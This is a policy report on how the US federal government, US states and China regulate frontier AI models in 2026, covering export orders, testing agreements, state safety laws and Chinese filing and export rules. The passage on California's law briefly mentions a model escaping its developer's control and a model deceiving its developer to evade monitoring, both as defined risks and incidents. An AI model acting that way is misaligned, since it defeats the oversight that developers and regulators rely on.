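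Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's statutory authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, which gave the court much less reason to decide whether it had. The withdrawal does not stop the department from sending a similar letter to someone else. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company that offers AI-driven cloud products to foreigners, particularly tools that look for software vulnerabilities.

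### A limit that nobody had published

Even if the order had been clearly lawful, developers would not have known how dangerous a model must be before officials restrict it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two possible tests. Under an incremental test, officials would restrict a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability test, they would restrict any model that has a sensitive ability, regardless of what else is on the market.

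Anthropic relied on the incremental test, arguing that other public models could do the same things. There is also a serious argument for the capability test. No government can recall an ability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model is truly new may act too late. The capability test is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But it would cover nearly every frontier model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with comparable hacking abilities. Leaving those models unrestricted is hard to reconcile with either test, unless officials knew something about Fable 5 that they did not disclose. One report, based on a single source, attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter.

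The uncertainty harmed the people the order was supposed to protect. Dozens of prominent security specialists warned that it might weaken American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Defenders find and repair flaws using the same abilities that attackers use, and a developer unsure where the limit lies has a reason to leave those abilities out.

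### Testing by agreement

At the same time, the administration had been building a voluntary system for examining new models. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI may evaluate the companies' models before and after public release. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the developers supply versions with few or no safeguards, which lets testers see what the model itself can do.

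CAISI cannot demand a model from a company that declines to take part, and a developer does not have to withhold a model after a worrying result. Hoefer observed that no published standard connects CAISI's findings to any restriction. In the case of Fable 5, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Lutnick made the decisions to impose and lift the order.

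The unit also has little independence from the administration. Its previous director reportedly lost the job after four days. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June that the White House had reined in the unit as national security concerns grew.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before Lutnick's letter. It moved much of the authority over testing towards the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive American systems. Officials were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, would determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials would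 share the results with developers only where they thought it appropriate.

The order also told officials to design a framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A developer cannot hold the government to the 30-day limit in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

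Nobody can use the order to make a developer submit a model or delay a release. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing them. But it preserves the powers that other laws give to departments, so Commerce could impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting it. The NSA's director can decide that a model is unusually dangerous, and Commerce can then look for a statute that lets it act.

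Lutnick's letter also changed the conditions under which companies decided whether to cooperate with the government. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown reported that the company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. The company may have agreed with the request on its merits, but it had also just seen officials take a rival's product off the market.

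### The unpublished framework of August

On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others went to the White House to review the framework that the June order called for. The administration decided not to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The public therefore knows its contents only from people who were told about them and were willing to talk.

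By their accounts, it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that neither criterion is clearly defined. Developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it together. The government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log access to it. One reported condition would also limit use of the model by the developer's own employees during the review. That could matter a good deal, since companies often use a model internally for months before they sell it.

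The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese releases that worry US officials most, from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, which smaller companies have no obvious way to obtain.

Officials cannot compel a submission under the framework, and a company that stays out breaks no law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, still called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to do the work where people could see and question it. There is good reason to keep the tests secret, because a published list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the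 tests. It is harder to justify hiding who must be tested and what happens after a bad result.

### The September accord

The White House accord of 29 September placed the checking inside the companies. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

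| Layer | Who does the work | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff who train and deploy the models | Capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and whether models enter systems they should not |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Whether the first layer's controls work and staff fix the problems they find |
| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls are working |
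| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Reports from the other three layers, and whether the company fixes the problems |

Each company's board committee gains authority in the sense that it can press management to repair a fault, but officials gain none. The accord leaves open turning the measures into law later, but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office oversees agencies including the NSA. Nothing released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. One of its members, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, but any power to act on broken promises belongs to the commission, not the task force.

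### The request to pause cryptography research

In the autumn, the NSA tried to slow AI research on cryptography by request alone. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet to keep payments, passwords and messages secret, and both told the government. The NSA then asked them to pause such work except in tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

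Reports differ on how far the companies complied. *The New York Times* reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work at the agency's request. According to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), Reuters added three days later that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, and one Reuters source said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. VandeHei (2026) wrote the same day in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

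In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic neither announced a pause nor mentioned the request. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to keep models from helping develop new attacks. They also objected to the reasoning behind a long pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

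If the Reuters account is right, three of the world's leading AI companies stopped work for weeks because of a request that had no legal force. That request was easier to accept because the companies had raised the alarm themselves, had their own reasons to keep the weaknesses from criminals, and did not have to withdraw a product that customers were paying for. Fable 5 was a harder case because Anthropic had a product on sale and disputed the danger. According to Sacks, the government resorted to an order in that case after a request failed.

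The NSA may already have more influence over releases than the June order suggests. VandeHei reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but does not name the models or the legal power officials used. A developer whose model was held back this way would have no published decision to challenge.

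In June Amodei called for a legal power to block releases. On 30 November he went further and wanted the government to have authority to halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The NSA has shared draft rules on cryptography with the companies. The rules would require security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limit what commercial models can do to find weaknesses, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

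## State laws in the United States and the federal attempt to override them

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the American statutes written to address catastrophic risk from the most capable models are state laws. California's took effect in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. The Trump administration wants a single national standard, and since December 2025 it has been trying to override state laws it considers too burdensome.

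### California and the company's own standard

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

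The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. California uses these figures only to define the risk that a company has to write about. Anthropic's proposed federal bill uses nearly the same figures, but a judge would consider them when deciding whether to halt a release.

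A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics. The framework must describe how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. The statute leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the developer, but requires it to comply with its own framework. A developer with a permissive framework may therefore legally release a model that a developer with a stricter one could not.

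The company can also loosen its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California leaves the developer to decide whether to hold back a model that falls short of the company's own standard, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

The state mostly gains information. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These confidential summaries are due every three months, unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. They could give officials some warning about a model that the public has not yet seen.

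Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt or killed as a result. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

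Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, amendments also narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

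The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company in the "large" class, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty covers missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and breaches of the company's own framework. It applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not face this penalty if they fail to. The act also protects safety staff who take concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, which may be the state's best chance of learning that a company has ignored its framework. The act does not let officials test a model, delay its release or order its withdrawal.

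### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law than it does now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that adopted California's revenue threshold. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

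New York still gives officials more information and authority. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that office can write rules and add reporting or publication duties without a new statute. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not the safety of the model, so the filing requirement is not a safety licence. A company that never files owes $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share.

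In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to bring in external auditors. Illinois will require an annual independent audit of every large frontier developer from January 2028, a duty with no counterpart in California or New York, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed barred the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and barred any payment that depends on the audit's result. It also let auditors see unredacted documents and required the company to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

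The auditor checks whether the developer has met its statutory duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. An audit could expose a developer that broke its commitments, but one whose framework contains only weak commitments could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

Colorado's law deals with a different danger, unfair decisions about people. Its 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" systems and imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and replaced the act in May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, though the state's older anti-discrimination law still applies.

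The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. A business must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain the tool's role. They can then ask the business to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Attorney General can define by rule what "materially influence" means. Until 2030, a business normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state sues. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

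| Power | California | New York | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | Developer | Developer, though officials can add disclosure duties | Developer | Older anti-discrimination law |
| Classify a system | Developer | Developer | Developer, with an outside audit of its compliance | The business, under the Attorney General's rules |
| Stop a release | Developer | Developer, once it has filed a statement | Developer, once it has filed a statement | Developer |
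| Punish a breach | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General, usually after 60 days to fix it |
| Review a decision | Courts, if the state sues | Courts, if the state sues | Courts, if the state sues | The business, at the person's request; courts, if the state sues |

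The power to punish is the only one that has clearly moved from companies to the state in all four. New York has also taken some control over what companies disclose, and Colorado has taken some over which tools its law covers.

### What the December 2025 order can do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It instructed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also told the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considers onerous. States with such laws lose access to the money in a federal broadband programme that is left over for purposes other than building networks.

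None of this repeals a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but this requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make. An executive order instructs federal officials. It can direct government lawyers to go to court, and it can attach conditions to grants if Congress has allowed for them. California's Attorney General can keep enforcing the state's act until a court or Congress intervenes. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued since the week of the signing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

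The administration's best legal argument is implied pre-emption, in which a court finds that a state law conflicts with federal law even though Congress never mentioned state law. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that applies this theory to laws like Colorado's. The doctrine is well established, but it requires a conflicting federal rule, and without a federal AI statute the government has to find that rule in older law. EPIC denies that the commission can pre-empt state law at all.

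No court has decided whether the theory works. The closest case was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the 2024 act. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April, blocking enforcement while the case was pending. The order did not settle whether the act was valid. Broadband Breakfast writes that Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's challenge could delay it. The date also depends on the Attorney General finishing the required rules, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

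Federal pressure has influenced state legislation even without a court ruling. Skadden considers Colorado's retreat a likely response to it. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with California's thresholds and public safety plans, and a House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate. The pressure did not stop New York from completing its amendments in March or Illinois from enacting its law in July.

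### Bills in Congress after the midterms

Congress could override state AI laws by statute but has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, notes that the draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the pre-emption.

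The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and purchasing conditions such as California's.

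Democrats then won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that turns its ban into "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep those more protective than the federal law. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

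Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must start again. Even then, 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump, who has ruled out federal AI regulation, could veto any bill that passes. House Democrats disagree about who should handle AI. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster because Democrats will hold 30 governorships.

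### One national rule or fifty experiments

One argument for a national rule is the volume of state legislation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a December panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He argued that such conflicts burden small firms most and may lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

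The association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate deserves little weight because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, it depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

The complaint about conflicting rules is also weaker for frontier models than for AI products in general. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred would meet the ordinary deadline in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers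 will offer their models nationwide, including in those states. The better argument for federal action on frontier models is that a catastrophe would cross state lines. Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, accepts that the federal government should handle such risks.

Supporters of state laws can point to what legislatures have learned from one another. California dropped mandatory audits, but Illinois adopted them a year later. New York shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois adopted the same deadline. The FRONTIER Act also uses the states' computing threshold. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and objects to even a short freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

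The states have drafted AI laws, but these have produced few results. Colorado abandoned its first law before anyone could see whether it reduced discrimination. Of the three frontier laws, only California's is in force, and the state's emergency office does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents until January 2027. Neither supporters nor opponents of state laws can yet show that one has prevented an accident or slowed a useful product.

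The effect of overriding state laws depends on what replaces them. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers and created no equivalent duties, companies would largely be left to enforce their own safety promises, apart from what older law covers. Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct contradictions. Trahan's floor partly does this, but a company could still face several sets of rules, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective". For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but no audit, in which case neither law would clearly be more protective.

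## Registration, security assessment and export licensing in China

Before a company opens a chatbot to the public in China, it needs acceptance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services. This requirement applies whether or not anyone suspects the model is dangerous. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed a second control, which would govern what AI technology developers may send abroad.

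### From finished model to public launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Few general chatbots are exempt, because a service that discusses almost any subject with millions of people could do either.

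The company does the security assessment itself or hires someone to do it. The tests come from a document that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued in February 2024. The committee then developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. It also sets sample sizes and pass marks.

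| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword and automatic classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
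| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last test must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses every question about politics.

The company then sends its provincial CAC office the assessment report, terms of service, blocked keywords and test questions. The office examines the file, can try out the model, and passes the case to the central CAC in Beijing for further review. The algorithm filing is a separate procedure that covers how the algorithm works and what it is for. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination "dual filing", in which the company files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial office.

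The 2023 measures set no deadline for this review and no formal procedure for refusal. If an office is dissatisfied, it asks for changes, and the company can make them and resubmit. The company can't lawfully launch the service without a filing number, and officials can order it to suspend the service if it does. The CAC lists the services that pass but not the ones that fail, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate.

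A developer that builds an app on someone else's filed model has an easier route and registers only with the provincial office. It must show users which model the app uses and that model's filing number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and provincial offices had registered another 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The national figure was 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These figures count services and do not equal the number of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

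Officials approve many services, including 133 in September and October alone. Providers still have duties after launch. For example, a mandatory standard that took effect in September 2025 requires them to label what their models generate, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2026).

### Uses that need no filing

The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can train a model of any size, and a bank can give one to its own staff, without asking the CAC. California requires large developers to report on catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but the Chinese measures do not.

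Rules on research ethics fill part of this gap. Since March 2026, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies have had to review AI work that raises ethical risks, and their own ethics committees do the first review. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, lists three kinds of work that outside experts must also examine:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect users' emotions or health
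- models able to steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings

The third kind could include some dangerous AI agents. But a developer can skip the expert review if it has already completed a filing that included an ethics review, and the institution proposing a project is the first to judge whether it is risky.

### Companion chatbots and the user thresholds

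Chatbots that act as friends or partners face an additional check under measures on "human-like interaction services", which five authorities issued in April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and study tools, and probably do not apply to providers based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

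The final text, available in Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires a provider to assess its service and send a report to the provincial CAC office on several occasions. These include launching the service or a new human-like feature, and reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Even a companion app with fifty users needs an assessment when it launches, and it needs another if it reaches either threshold.

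The assessment includes how the provider recognises a user in crisis and protects children and old people. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The provincial office reviews the reports on paper each year and can inspect the company. App stores must also check the assessment and refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

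Officials can order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct a breach or if the breach is serious. The accompanying fine is at most 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the service has harmed someone's life or health. For a large company, the order to stop matters far more than the fine. The CAC's notice for September and October listed one newly filed service of this kind.

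### Who holds which power

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a government agency and the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Both names appear on its website. The Party therefore directs the regulator without going through a separate ministry.

| Body | Main powers over AI |
|---|---|
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (Party) | Sets the political direction of internet and AI policy |
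| Central CAC | Coordinates the other regulators, completes national filings and handles algorithm filings |
| Provincial CAC offices | Receive filings, register apps built on filed models, review companion services and inspect providers |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Supervises the telecoms and technology industries and helps write and enforce the rules |
| Ministry of Public Security (the police) | Supervises network security and investigates crimes |
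| Ministry of Commerce, with the science ministry | Lists technologies whose export is banned or needs a licence |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Directs industrial policy and can lead security reviews of foreign takeovers |

Most of the AI rules divide authority in the same way. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which regulate deepfakes and similar media, the CAC coordinates, while the telecoms authority and the police each supervise within their own remit. The 2023 measures needed the agreement of six other bodies, including the education ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

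These rules are ministerial measures, which rank below statutes passed by the national legislature. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI to that statute. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It creates no licence and names no single AI regulator. The amendment also raised penalties, which has a more immediate effect. An operator that fails to stop prohibited content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are especially serious. These fines also apply to chatbot operators, because the 2023 measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties.

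China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. The most likely reason is that ministries can write and revise measures within months, while a statute would fix definitions for years in a field that changes quickly. A statute would also require deciding which ministry leads, and it could impose costs on an industry the leadership wants to grow. The government has instead added a new measure for each problem it considers pressing, from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to companion chatbots in 2026.

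### The draft export list of 16 October 2026

The CAC's filing system governs what people in China can use. China also controls which technologies foreigners can obtain, through a catalogue of those whose export it bans or restricts. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of which concern AI. Of those 23, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

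The ministries previously used the catalogue in a technology dispute in 2020, when they added algorithms to it after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

The proposed bans cover tools that generate malicious code and change it to escape detection, if the tools meet set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents for use in such systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category. A model trained on less sensitive "important data" would need a licence even if the data never left the country. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception where such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets further conditions,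 such as preventing the model from reproducing it.

For the most capable models, the draft has three tests. A developer would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model meets any one of them:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, source code and architecture, along with methods for training the model and running it faster.

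The first test, on training computation, uses the same figure as California's law but currently has almost no effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The second test, on parameter count, already covers four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and often build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each answer. Such a model can be very large without an enormous training run, so its size is a better guide than its training computation. A laboratory could still avoid the second test by keeping a model just below 2 trillion parameters.

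The ranking test gives officials the most discretion. The draft refers to rankings by mainstream Chinese and foreign evaluators and large industry platforms, but does not specify which lists count. The rankings might cover overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how often customers call the model. Evaluators frequently disagree, so a model could be eleventh on one list and eighth on another. A model could also come to need a licence because it became popular.

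The ministries have not adopted the list. Comments closed on 15 November, and five days later Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of the controls as unsettled. But an interim duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement. A company must register with the commerce ministry before exporting a listed technology, and exports already under way must also be registered. The duty covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and transfers of control to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases.

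Registration is separate from licensing. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), though the ministry can later disagree with this self-classification. Early registrations seem to have gone quickly. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state-media account's report that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration, and interprets the requirement as a way to collect data before officials settle the final list.

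Following a recent case, the new catalogue includes changes of control. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. The National Development and Reform Commission led a security review that forced the parties to undo the deal. Under the new catalogue, a similar sale could also need an export licence.

### Using a model and receiving it

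Unlike the American order of June 2026, the Chinese draft does not treat a foreigner's use of a chatbot as an export. The commerce ministry says the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. No licence is needed when a customer in Brazil uses a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the customer receives only answers. A light version that runs on the customer's own device is also outside the controls, although Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the ministry has not defined how light it has to be.

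A developer needs an export licence to give a foreign customer a model's weights to run independently, even if the developer keeps the intellectual property. Moving the weights to the developer's own cloud servers abroad is also an export, but the developer could get an automatic licence because it keeps control of them. These rules give Chinese companies a reason to sell access to their models instead of copies.

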